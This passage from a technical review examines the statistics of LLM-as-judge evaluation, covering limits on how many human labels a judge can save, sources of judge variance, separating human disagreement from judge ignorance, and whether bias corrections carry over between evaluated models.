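High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge's bias can be as large as its rate of disagreement with the labels, and it can raise one model's score while lowering another's. Its raw scores are therefore only certain to rank two models correctly when their true scores differ by more than twice that rate. With 90% agreement, that is a gap of 20 points. Leading models often differ by a few points, so a guaranteed ranking would require agreement above 99% for every model. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to rank the ten best models of July 2024 on a set of exam questions, and the resulting order was far from correct.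 They also simulated a judge that gave the correct label only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and it preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

### The savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues tested their limit with the leading models of 2024 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each judge answered the questions itself, and its answers replaced the official key, which made judging exactly as hard as doing the task.

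The factor stayed below two, and often well below it, for every pair except when the strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The pairs below two included some that the theorem doesn't cover, such as GPT-4 judging the weaker Llama 3 70B.

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts, GPT-4 compared the answers of six older models, and the majority vote of human experts was the label. The factor approached two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model in the experiment judged the weakest.

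These figures are best cases, because they assume unlimited verdicts and a perfectly chosen weight. Other researchers' results are similar. Dorner and colleagues note that in earlier studies of PPI for evaluating language models, the gain rarely exceeded 50% and was always below 100%. Divekar's product-search test gave a factor of 1.6.

### What graded scores add

A pass-or-fail verdict leaves out how confident the judge was, so a judge that reports probabilities might save more labels. Dorner and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. For each four-option question, they used the probability that Llama gave to the evaluated model's answer as the score.

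This raised the factor for every model. The factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, and much further for Llama 2 7B.

Theory predicts this pattern. To compare a graded judge with the evaluated model, Dorner and colleagues convert the judge's scores into accurate probabilities of success, then compute its *soft agreement*, the average probability it assigns to the true label. If the soft agreement is no higher than the evaluated model's success rate, PPI++ again can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The proof covers only PPI and its weighted version, not every unbiased method as the pass-or-fail theorem does.

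By the same argument, if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, with ε below one, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at most quadruple the effective number of labels, and one that makes a tenth as many could multiply it by at most twenty.

### Ways around the limit

The twofold limit on label savings holds only when judging is about as hard as the task itself. Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Developers also test many small, cheap models, and a strong judge can save many labels in those tests.

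Better sampling might also let a judge save more labels. In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the items into groups and labels some from each, so that no group is over-represented by chance. A judge that is weaker overall than the model it evaluates might be stronger on some groups. Dorner and colleagues tested this on the 57 MMLU subjects. The factor stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, and it exceeded two in only six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

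Grouping the items by the judge's score is more promising. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, divided items into ten groups by score, labelled a quarter of all items, and took a weighted average of the human labels without a correction formula. On three sets of human preferences, simple sampling had 1.07 to 1.62 times the mean squared error of this method.

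Stratifying into score groups and correcting with PPI++ mostly produce the same saving. When Liu and colleagues used a correction instead of the score groups, they got nearly the same range of gains. Adding the best possible linear correction to the groups reduced the error by only a further 1% to 5%. A developer therefore can't expect to multiply the gain from stratifying by the gain from PPI++.

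On AttributedQA, which tests whether the evidence a system cites supports its answer, the ratio was above two for more than half of the 19 systems and reached 2.96 for one. Checking an answer here is probably easier than producing one, since the automatic scorer only has to compare the answer with a passage.

Liu and colleagues found that allocating more labels to answers where the judge's confidence was low halved the error for one AttributedQA system but raised it by 72% for another. For the second system, the scorer's confidence in its top group of answers was almost complete, so the method reduced that group's labels from 25 to 5, even though people rejected 23% of the answers in it.

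The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use features of the items. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a method that uses features of each comparison to predict where the judge will agree with people, and relies on the judge mainly there. On 5,360 human comparisons, this method had a clearly lower error than PPI++, which barely improved on labels alone because the judge's preferences were only weakly related to people's. Developers can also accept a little bias to lower the variance, as Shen and colleagues do by bounding the judge's error rates.

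### When labels alone are better

PPI++ can do worse than labels alone when there are too few labels to estimate well how much weight to give the judge's scores. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves, for normally distributed scores, that the judge helps only above a certain sample size. If the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the labels, PPI++ does worse than labels alone at every sample size.

Arawjo recommends a minimum ρ² of about 0.4, and the theorem limits ρ² to at most 0.5 when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, so the range for judging strong models is narrow.

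The Rogan-Gladen correction has a higher bar, since it beats labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. Lee and colleagues map the true rates at which a judge clears it. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, with a very large test set and many labels, the true rate must lie within

1/2 ± √( 1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²) )

| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the corrected judge beats labels alone |
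|---|---|
| 0.85 | none |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

When ρ² is 0.5, the Rogan-Gladen correction only matches the precision of labels alone, while PPI++ would double the effective number of labels. By the theorem, ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so the Rogan-Gladen correction cannot beat labels alone in that case if the developer labels a random sample.

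In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, eight models from 2026 each judged the other seven, which gave 56 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated η, the number of labels needed without a judge divided by the number needed with a judge and a Rogan-Gladen correction. They assumed unlimited verdicts and the best possible split of labels between right and wrong answers.

On 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, η exceeded one for only 6 of the 56 pairs. The highest η was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were 84% accurate but η was 0.25, so correcting them took four times as many labels as using no judge. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, no pair had an η above one.

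These results understate how useful judges can be, because Rogan-Gladen uses the verdicts inefficiently. The variance formulas imply that PPI++ could multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1 + η, which is a gain of up to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5. The same formula implies that in 50 of the 56 pairs, and in every pair on MMMU-Pro, no unbiased correction could have more than doubled that number. The limit that Dorner and colleagues observed in 2024 therefore still holds for most pairs of newer models.

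Judge verdicts also cost money. If c_L is the price of a verdict and c_H the price of a human label, the Rogan-Gladen route is cheaper than labels alone only when

( √A + √(D × c_L/c_H) )² < θ(1 − θ)

Here A measures the uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and D measures the uncertainty about how often it passes answers. For the six favourable pairs, using the judge saved money once a human label cost more than about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55. An expert's label could easily cost more than most of these amounts. But the calculation leaves out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to label.

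Choosing which answers to label can also make an estimate more precise without a judge. In the same experiments, the researchers grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's self-reported confidence and labelled 200 of them, drawing from each group in proportion to its size. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points, whereas the textbook formula gives about 2.76 for a simple random sample. This improvement is equivalent to having about 1.26 times as many labels, as much as Claude Sonnet 5 could have added as a judge. However, dividing the 200 labels equally among the groups raised the error to 4.56 points.

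The choice of outputs for people to grade matters even more when comparing systems. On six translation datasets, Gao and colleagues compared having people score both systems on the same source texts with having them score each system on different texts. Using different texts more than doubled the variance on three of the datasets. Using the same texts therefore reduced the variance there by more than a judge can for a strong model, and it required no extra labels.

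### More labels still help

The theorem limits only the judge's contribution, and more labels can keep narrowing the confidence interval. For the model that succeeds on 92% of items, 100 labels alone give a 95% interval of plus or minus 5.3 points. Adding unlimited verdicts from the judge with 90% agreement reduces that margin to 5.1 points, while adding 300 labels instead reduces it to 2.7.

Dorner and colleagues argue that a few labels and a huge number of verdicts can't replace a large set of labels, though they don't dispute that a correction removes a judge's average bias. Halving the number of labels can still save a lot of money when experts do the grading, but a developer who needs thousands of labels without a judge will usually still need thousands with one.

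A developer can check how many labels the judge is likely to save before paying for a large run, because estimating ρ² only requires the judge to grade items that people have already labelled. The estimate will be rough for a very good model. At a 92% success rate, 100 labels include only about eight failures, and ρ² depends heavily on how many of them the judge catches.

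## The case that some judge error is beyond the reach of labels

A judge can give two different verdicts on the same answer, and no number of human labels will stop this. People also disagree with one another, so even the best possible prediction of their opinions would be wrong about some of them. Labels can still correct an average despite both problems, but a developer who only collects labels will leave some sources of the judge's error untouched.

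### How much verdicts vary

The simplest test of a judge's consistency is to run it twice. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 hard prompts three times. The instructions were identical each time, and the temperature was set to zero, which should make a model's output most repeatable. The overall score hardly moved, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts switched between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. These changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Close calls were the least stable. A rerun changed 43% of the outcomes where the judge had shown no preference, and about 5% of those where its preference was strongest.

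Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated 29 comparisons 50 times each with two small OpenAI judges. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same comparison. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, so the figure is probably higher than for ordinary comparisons.

Verdicts also depend on how the developer words the instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings that ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They ran each wording twice and subtracted the judge's disagreement with itself to account for run-to-run noise. Rewording still changed verdicts on all four tasks. The effect was largest, about three times the next largest, when judges rated summaries from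 1 to 5.

Larger edits to the instructions change more outcomes. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed, 6.7 points more than reruns alone would explain, though the overall score moved by only half a point. Asking for a verdict without reasoning changed 41.6% of outcomes, mostly into ties. This version of the judge was much more consistent across reruns, with only 5.6% of its outcomes changing, but those outcomes consistently differed from the original judge's.

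Changing the judge model has a similar effect. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved Yorke's overall score by 0.2 points and changed 38.3% of the outcomes. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges' scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.22, depending on the criterion. Scores from ten runs of a single judge had a standard deviation of about 0.05.

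### Dividing the variance among its sources

Generalizability theory is a method for working out how much each of these sources contributes. Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that the method estimates how far a score obtained under one set of conditions would hold under others that the researcher finds equally acceptable. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational tests, where a student's mark depends on the choice of questions and examiners as well as on the student. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to human and AI markers of essays.

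The researcher first has several judges grade every item under several wordings, and repeats each combination. Each score is then a sum of effects:

score = overall mean + item + judge + wording + interactions + run noise

The item effect is large if some answers are much better than others, and the judge effect is large if some judges are much more lenient than others. An interaction is an effect specific to a combination, such as one judge being unusually harsh on one answer. Run noise is the variation in scores when the same judgement is repeated under identical conditions.

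If the effects are independent, their variances add up. Write V(judge) for the variance of the judge effect, and so on. For an average over N items, M judges, W wordings and R runs,

variance = V(item)/N + V(judge)/M + V(wording)/W + V(item × judge)/(N × M) + V(item × wording)/(N × W) + V(judge × wording)/(M × W) + V(run)/(N × M × W × R)

The formula divides each source of error only by the number of times the researcher has sampled that source. Run noise shrinks as any part of the test grows, so it matters little in a large test. The judge effect shrinks only with more judges, so using a million items with one judge does not reduce it at all.

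Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured these sources on 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges decided whether each reply was safe. The shares below are of the variance of the average safety score:

| Source | Share of variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | more judges |
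| Item | 20.8% | more items |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | more items or judges |
| Judge × wording | 12.4% | more judges or wordings |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% | more wordings |
| Run noise | under 0.5% | more of anything |

The judges agreed that most replies were safe, and the variation came mainly from the 6% that were borderline. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error but cost nine times as much. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work.

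How much the choice of judge affects scores depends heavily on the task. In the multilingual study *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), it explained 8.7% of the variance in individual scores overall, but 43.8% for summaries and 0.6% for translations. The prompting strategy explained only 1.2% by itself, but its interaction with the judge explained 5.6%, so changing the prompt can raise one judge's scores and lower another's.

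A calculation shows how stubborn the judge effect is. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models score answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance was 0.634 between questions, 0.076 between repeated answers to the same question and 0.339 between judges, with 0.564 left over. Their formula then gives these standard deviations for GPT-5.2's average score, measured around the average that all five judges would give:

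| Design | Judge calls | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 questions, one judge | 80 | 0.60 |
| 8,000 questions, one judge | 8,000 | 0.58 |
| 80 questions, two judges on each | 160 | 0.37 |
| 80 questions, five judges on each | 400 | 0.10 |
| 80 questions, five judges taking turns | 80 | 0.13 |

Using a hundred times as many questions makes almost no difference to the error. The paper proposes letting the five judges take turns, which removes most of the error at no extra cost because the biases of the lenient and strict judges cancel out.

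Comparisons between models suffer from a related problem, since a judge can favour some models over others. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much of the variation in models' scores reflects differences that hold across judges. With a single judge, this share has a ceiling that more items can't raise:

ceiling = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × judge) ]

On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was 0.80 for a panel of six current judges. It fell to 0.60 when Anand added three more judges, including an old one and a deliberately weak one. When the judges compared each answer with a rival's instead of scoring it alone, the ceiling was 0.99, which is almost no limit, although that test covered only 11 systems. However, the judges then favoured whichever answer came first, an effect of 8.6 percentage points.

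A developer can't find any of these shares by running one judge once. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, computed a standard reliability statistic from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 180 short answers and got 0.522. Error-free labels gave 0.523, even though 4.7% of the judge's verdicts were wrong, so the statistic mainly reflected the set of answers. To isolate the judge's contribution, a developer has to vary the judge or its instructions, or compare its verdicts with trusted labels.

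### What labels do to each source

These formulas don't include human labels. Labelling one answer doesn't change what the judge will output for the next, and it doesn't make two judges' outputs more similar, so labels can't reduce the variance.

Labels can, however, remove the effect of choosing one judge over another. The five judges gave GPT-5.2 averages of 7.9, 8.5, 8.7, 8.8 and 9.7. Suppose people would have given it an average of 8.0. With enough labels, a developer would find that the first judge is 0.1 points too strict and the last is 1.7 points too lenient, and correcting each judge's bias would bring all five averages to 8.0. The judge effect is the largest item in Messing's table and also the easiest to correct with labels. Labels can also correct the effect of a wording that makes the judge stricter, provided that the developer uses the same wording on the labelled and unlabelled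 items. A developer who later changes the judge can keep the labels and have the new judge grade the labelled items.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as error. Without human labels, researchers have to define error as distance from the average score of a panel of judges. Adding judges brings a score closer to that average, while adding labels brings it closer to the score people would give. If every judge on the panel is a point too lenient, the average is too, and adding similar judges won't reveal the error.

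Messing found that the usual 95% confidence interval from one judge and one wording contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, and that coverage fell as the sample grew. This result is limited because the "true value" was the average over three judges and five wordings, although human votes were available. Anand compared the average of a panel of judges with experts' ratings of summaries. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving before the panel reached full size.

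Labels can correct Anand's ceiling too, but more of them are needed. If a judge favours one model, the developer needs labels on that model's answers to measure the bias, and on the answers of every other model in the comparison. This same requirement made corrected rankings worse than raw ones when Lee and colleagues had few labels.

Labels help least with run noise and a judge's peculiar reactions to particular answers. When verdicts are averaged, both errors weaken the correlation between verdicts and labels, so using the judge saves fewer labels. Labels remove neither error from a single verdict, and repeating the judgment works better. Yagubyan found that a majority vote of 11 runs was needed to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Messing averaged scores over three judges and five wordings, which raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% without using any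 labels. When the judges picked a winner directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

Running a judge several times and taking the majority vote only gives the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge wrongly passes an answer in 80% of runs, a majority vote of 11 runs will wrongly pass it about 99% of the time.

### Disagreement and ignorance

Reviewers often disagree about whether a reply is harmful, so the human verdict isn't always the fixed target assumed so far. This disagreement is one source of the irreducible error in single verdicts. More labels would measure the disagreement more precisely, but they wouldn't resolve it.

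Lail tries to separate this disagreement from the judge's lack of information about what people think. Statisticians call the first *aleatoric* uncertainty and the second *epistemic* uncertainty. The distinction is useful because developers should collect labels where the judge lacks that information, not where people disagree.

In Lail's model, the judge predicts what share of people would choose each label instead of giving a single verdict. The developer decides how many human labels this prediction is worth, a number that Lail calls *trust* and writes as λ. Suppose the judge predicts that 70% of people will choose label A, 20% B and 10% C, and its trust is five labels. The prediction counts as 3.5 votes for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. If five people then label the item, and one chooses A and four choose B, the totals are 4.5, 5 and 0.5. The new estimate is 45% A, 50% B and 5% C.

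These totals define a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over the ways opinion might be split. Its centre is the current estimate, and it narrows as the number of votes grows. A regression sets λ separately for each item, using features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes with the prompt, and how similar the item is to others that already have labels. The developer fits the regression on ordinary labels and needs no further calls to the judge.

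The next step uses *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over the possible labels. It is zero if everyone chooses the same label and highest if opinion is evenly split. The entropy of the current estimate is exactly the sum of two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement + ignorance

Expected disagreement is the average entropy of the splits that are still plausible. Ignorance is the information one more label is expected to give about the true split.

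Imagine two replies, each with an estimated 50–50 split between "harmful" and "harmless". The estimate for one rests on evidence worth two labels, and the estimate for the other on evidence worth 100:

| Evidence | Total uncertainty | Expected disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 labels | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 100 labels | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

A developer who sends the most uncertain items to experts would treat these two replies alike. But another label would be informative about the first reply and add almost no information about the second, because people really are divided about it.

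Lail first tested the method where the truth was known, using 500 imaginary three-sided dice, each with its own bias. A roll of a die stood for one person's label. GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of the dice, ranging from uninformative to nearly complete, and predicted how 100 rolls of each die would turn out. As Lail revealed up to ten actual rolls per die, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052. The estimate of disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

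Each estimate also tracked the quantity it was meant to measure across the dice. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error of the prediction and only 0.08 with true disagreement. Estimated disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with error. The judge's own confidence was useless for this purpose, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it allowed a nearly perfect prediction.

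This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but weaker evidence about people, because a die's randomness is fixed by design, while some human disagreement comes from carelessness. With only one label per person, Lail's method can't separate carelessness from real disagreement, so it counts both as disagreement.

The second test used real opinions from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail revealed between zero and ten labels per pair, chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling, and measured how much closer the new labels brought the estimates to the opinions of people whose labels the method had not used. The error of an estimate is the sum of its absolute differences from the true shares of the three labels.

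| How the pairs were chosen | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Greatest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Greatest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing pairs to label by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But labelling the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well; the difference of 0.7 was far too small to distinguish from zero. The two methods performed similarly because the judge was about equally unfamiliar with every pair. The regression's predictions nearly all had the same weight, equivalent to about five labels, so ignorance depended almost entirely on how many labels a pair already had.

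The result is also somewhat weaker evidence because Lail compared seven rules and the planned main comparison was inconclusive. The rule tested in that comparison, which ranks pairs by the expected benefit of one more label, removed 12.7 units. Lail also works for Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools. The paper reports these weaknesses openly. The experiments support the distinction between disagreement and ignorance, but they don't yet show that a developer needs the regression to use that distinction.

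### Separating severity and preferences from noise

A judge's disagreement with people can be systematic even when it looks random. Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, use *generalised linear models* to distinguish systematic disagreement from noise. Such a model adds up the effects of several factors and converts the sum into the probability of each possible score. The Institute's short introduction, *LLM judges on trial*, recommends this method because it can assess the judge and the evaluated models in one analysis.

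The simplest version of the model has one effect for the grader. It takes answers that both a researcher and a judge have scored, places each answer on a continuous scale of quality, and estimates the cut-off points between one score and the next. It also estimates the judge's *severity*, which is how far the judge's scores are shifted along that scale compared with the researcher's.

Dubois and colleagues then add terms for more specific habits. An effect for each combination of grader and evaluated model can reveal a judge that favours its own model family. For comparisons between two answers, they include the difference in length:

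log-odds of choosing the first answer = average + effect of the pair of models + effect of the grader + slope × difference in length

Each grader has its own slope. If a judge's slope is 0.5 per 100 extra tokens and it would otherwise be undecided, it chooses an answer that is 100 tokens longer 62% of the time, and one that is 200 tokens longer 73% of the time. The researcher can compare this slope with that of human graders, who may also prefer longer answers.

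The model can also be used to find out why graders disagree. In one example, a standard measure of agreement was below zero, which would normally suggest that the judges were useless. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated severity and simulated the scores again, agreement rose substantially. Most of the disagreement had come from judges that were consistently stricter than people, an error that labels can fix.

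All the data in these examples are simulated, as they are in the later version of the paper, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). These simulations show that the method can recover habits the researchers built into the data, but not how much of a real judge's error consists of such habits.

Human labels are necessary for most of this. If judge A gives a model higher scores than judge B does, either judge A is too generous or judge B is too harsh, and only a trusted score can show which. In Kishore's simulation, three judge models under four wordings gave highly reliable scores, which had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score. Yet the judges rewarded length more than people did, by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of length. A regression of the difference between judge and human scores on length revealed this bias, which more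 runs, wordings and judges could not have done because all the judges shared it.

Some terms need many more labels than others. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and the human score for an answer has a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 labels, the standard error of the judge's severity is 0.2 points. If the labels are spread evenly over five models, the standard error of the judge's preference for one model over the other four is 0.5 points. The standard error of a length slope is about 0.2 points per standard deviation of length, so an effect as small as Kishore's would be hard to detect without averaging several human and judge scores for each answer, as Kishore did.

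| Part of the judge's error | What labels can establish |
|---|---|
| Constant severity | its size, from any random sample of labelled answers |
| Preference for one model | its size, if each model has its own labels |
| Preference for length | the slope, if the labelled answers vary enough in length |
| Reaction to one particular answer | its size for that answer only |
| Run noise | nothing that repeated runs wouldn't show more cheaply |
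| Disagreement among people | its extent, if several people label the same answers |

Whether an error counts as habit or noise depends on which terms the researcher includes in the statistical model. If a judge marks down answers with bullet points and the model has no term for them, the resulting errors count as noise, and labels appear unable to correct them. Labels can still correct an average, whatever the cause of the bias, but a developer can correct a habit in single verdicts only after finding it.

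## Whether a correction learned on one model holds for another

A developer who tests a new model every month can save labels by applying a correction learned on one model to all the others, provided the judge makes the same mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers. With ten models and 200 labels per correction, a shared correction takes 200 labels instead of 2,000. If the judge's error rates differ between models, applying the shared correction can make the comparison between models less accurate, however many labels the developer collects on the original model.

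### When a correction can carry over

Two models rarely have the same true rate, and this difference biases PPI but not Rogan-Gladen, as in the earlier example of an unrepresentative calibration set. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.65 on both models, so J is 0.30. Model A is right 60% of the time and has an expected raw score of 0.53, while model B is right 65% of the time and has an expected raw score of 0.545. PPI adds A's shortfall of 0.07 to B's score, which gives 0.615, whereas Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 0.65.

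Reusing the Rogan-Gladen correction on another model requires the judge's error rates to be the same for both models. Lee and colleagues state this condition as the judge's verdict depending on whether an answer is correct, but not on which model wrote it.

Fiedler proves that a shared PPI++ estimate is unbiased only if its weight is 1/J, and that PPI++ with this weight is equivalent to Rogan-Gladen. Adapting PPI++ for reuse therefore doesn't provide an alternative to Rogan-Gladen.

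Lee and colleagues defend their condition on the grounds that developers normally use the same judge and the same instructions on both sets of answers. This is a weak defence, because an unchanged judge can still react differently to different answers. They suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers, which would deal only with the differences a developer thinks to measure. It wouldn't help if B's mistakes are harder to spot than A's, as they may well be if B is the better model.

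### What happens when the judge's error rates change

Suppose the developer learns the judge's error rates on A and uses them to correct both models. When the developer subtracts one corrected score from the other, the specificity terms cancel, leaving

estimated gap = (raw score of B − raw score of A) / J on A

The true gap between the models is 0.05. This table shows what the developer would find with a very large test set, depending on how the judge treats B:

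| Judge's error rates on B | Raw gap | Corrected gap | 95% interval with 1,000 labels from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.65, as on A | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.040 to 0.060 |
| Both 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.080 to 0.120 |
| Both 0.575 | −0.0075 | −0.025 | −0.030 to −0.020 |
| Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.60 | 0.065 | 0.217 | 0.173 to 0.260 |

If the judge is slightly more accurate on model B's outputs than on model A's, the estimated gap between the models doubles, and if it is slightly less accurate, the better model looks worse. More labels on A's outputs would narrow the confidence intervals but not shift their centres.

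A shared correction also can't change which of two models scores higher, because the formula only divides the raw gap between them by a positive number. It therefore doesn't help a developer who only wants a ranking. If the raw scores put the models in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and makes the gap look bigger.

The error in the corrected gap is

[ θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity ] / J on A

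where θ is B's true rate and the changes run from A to B. In the table's second row, this is (0.65 × 0.05 − 0.35 × 0.05) / 0.30 = 0.05. Dividing by J amplifies any mismatch, by a factor of 3.3 here and by 10 if J were 0.1. Fiedler derives the same amplification and shows that no other way of sharing a correction avoids it.

In the second and third rows, sensitivity and specificity move in the same direction, so the errors they cause partly cancel. In the last row, the judge is more lenient towards B, so sensitivity rises while specificity falls, and the errors add up. This row has the largest error even though J is 0.30 on both models, so equal values of J don't show that a correction is safe to share.

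Fiedler simulated a true gap of 0.05 with equal sensitivity and specificity, the milder case. When J differed by 0.05 between the models, the shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true gap too often, even with a moderately good judge. Fiedler then fixed J at 0.3 on one model and raised it on the other. By the time the difference reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger error than the raw scores. PPI++ with labels from both models remained fairly stable throughout.

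### A reversed result on exam questions

Fiedler also tested two real judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, on MMLU-Pro answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The shared correction used labels on Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 were a new model with no labels.

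In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points. But Mistral Large passed only 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's. Its J was 0.094 on Gemma 3 (95% interval −0.056 to 0.247) and 0.382 on Qwen (0.276 to 0.494). These are the estimated gaps in biology, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.048 | +0.048 |
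| Raw scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from both | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
| PPI++, labels from both | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |

The raw scores already had the wrong sign, and for Mistral Large the shared correction multiplied the mistake by 2.6 (1 divided by its J on Qwen). Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided a confident mistake but gave intervals too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ found the right winner, but it overestimated the gap by about 9 to 10 points. When J is this low, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labels. Fiedler split the questions into labelled and test sets only once, so an unlucky split may explain some of the overestimate.

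The set-up may also exaggerate how differently judges treat models, because a correct answer with a thin explanation would fail, and one model might give such answers more often than another.

In biology, the 95% interval for the difference in J between the models excluded zero for both judges, which was a clear warning that a shared correction could fail. In mathematics, the intervals included zero, so there was no such warning. The models were practically tied in mathematics, with a true gap of +0.003, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 0.089, with an interval from −0.156 to −0.030.

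Engineering questions produced the lenient pattern from the last row of the worked example. Mistral Large caught 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, while passing slightly more of Gemma 3's right ones. The interval for the difference in J included zero again, but the shared correction estimated a gap of 0.208 when the true gap was 0.012. This result supports Fiedler's recommendation to report sensitivity and specificity as well as J for each model. Fiedler treats similar values of J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

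### Translation systems and product updates

Machine translation researchers found the same problem before LLM judges became common. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) reported preliminary signs that a metric's error rates vary between systems, and recommended estimating them separately for each one. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) then measured the effect for XCOMET, a leading automatic metric, on 15 Chinese-to-English systems. Experts had scored 1,177 passages from each system on a scale where errors take the score below zero. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average expert score of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst.

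Von Däniken and colleagues' results also show that a correction can misjudge systems even when the developer has labels from all of them, if those labels are pooled. They fitted a single curve from XCOMET scores to expert scores, using the more than 17,000 ratings from all the systems. The gap between the best and worst systems was 1.7 points on the curve, compared with 4.5 points in the expert scores, and the curve ranked the worst system 12th out of 15.

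Two versions of the same product should be much more alike than 15 translation systems, but developers usually want to detect much smaller differences between them. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, considers a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a change that raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured pass rate rises by 1.7 points. If its sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version, it wrongly fails another 1.95% of the new answers, and the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points.

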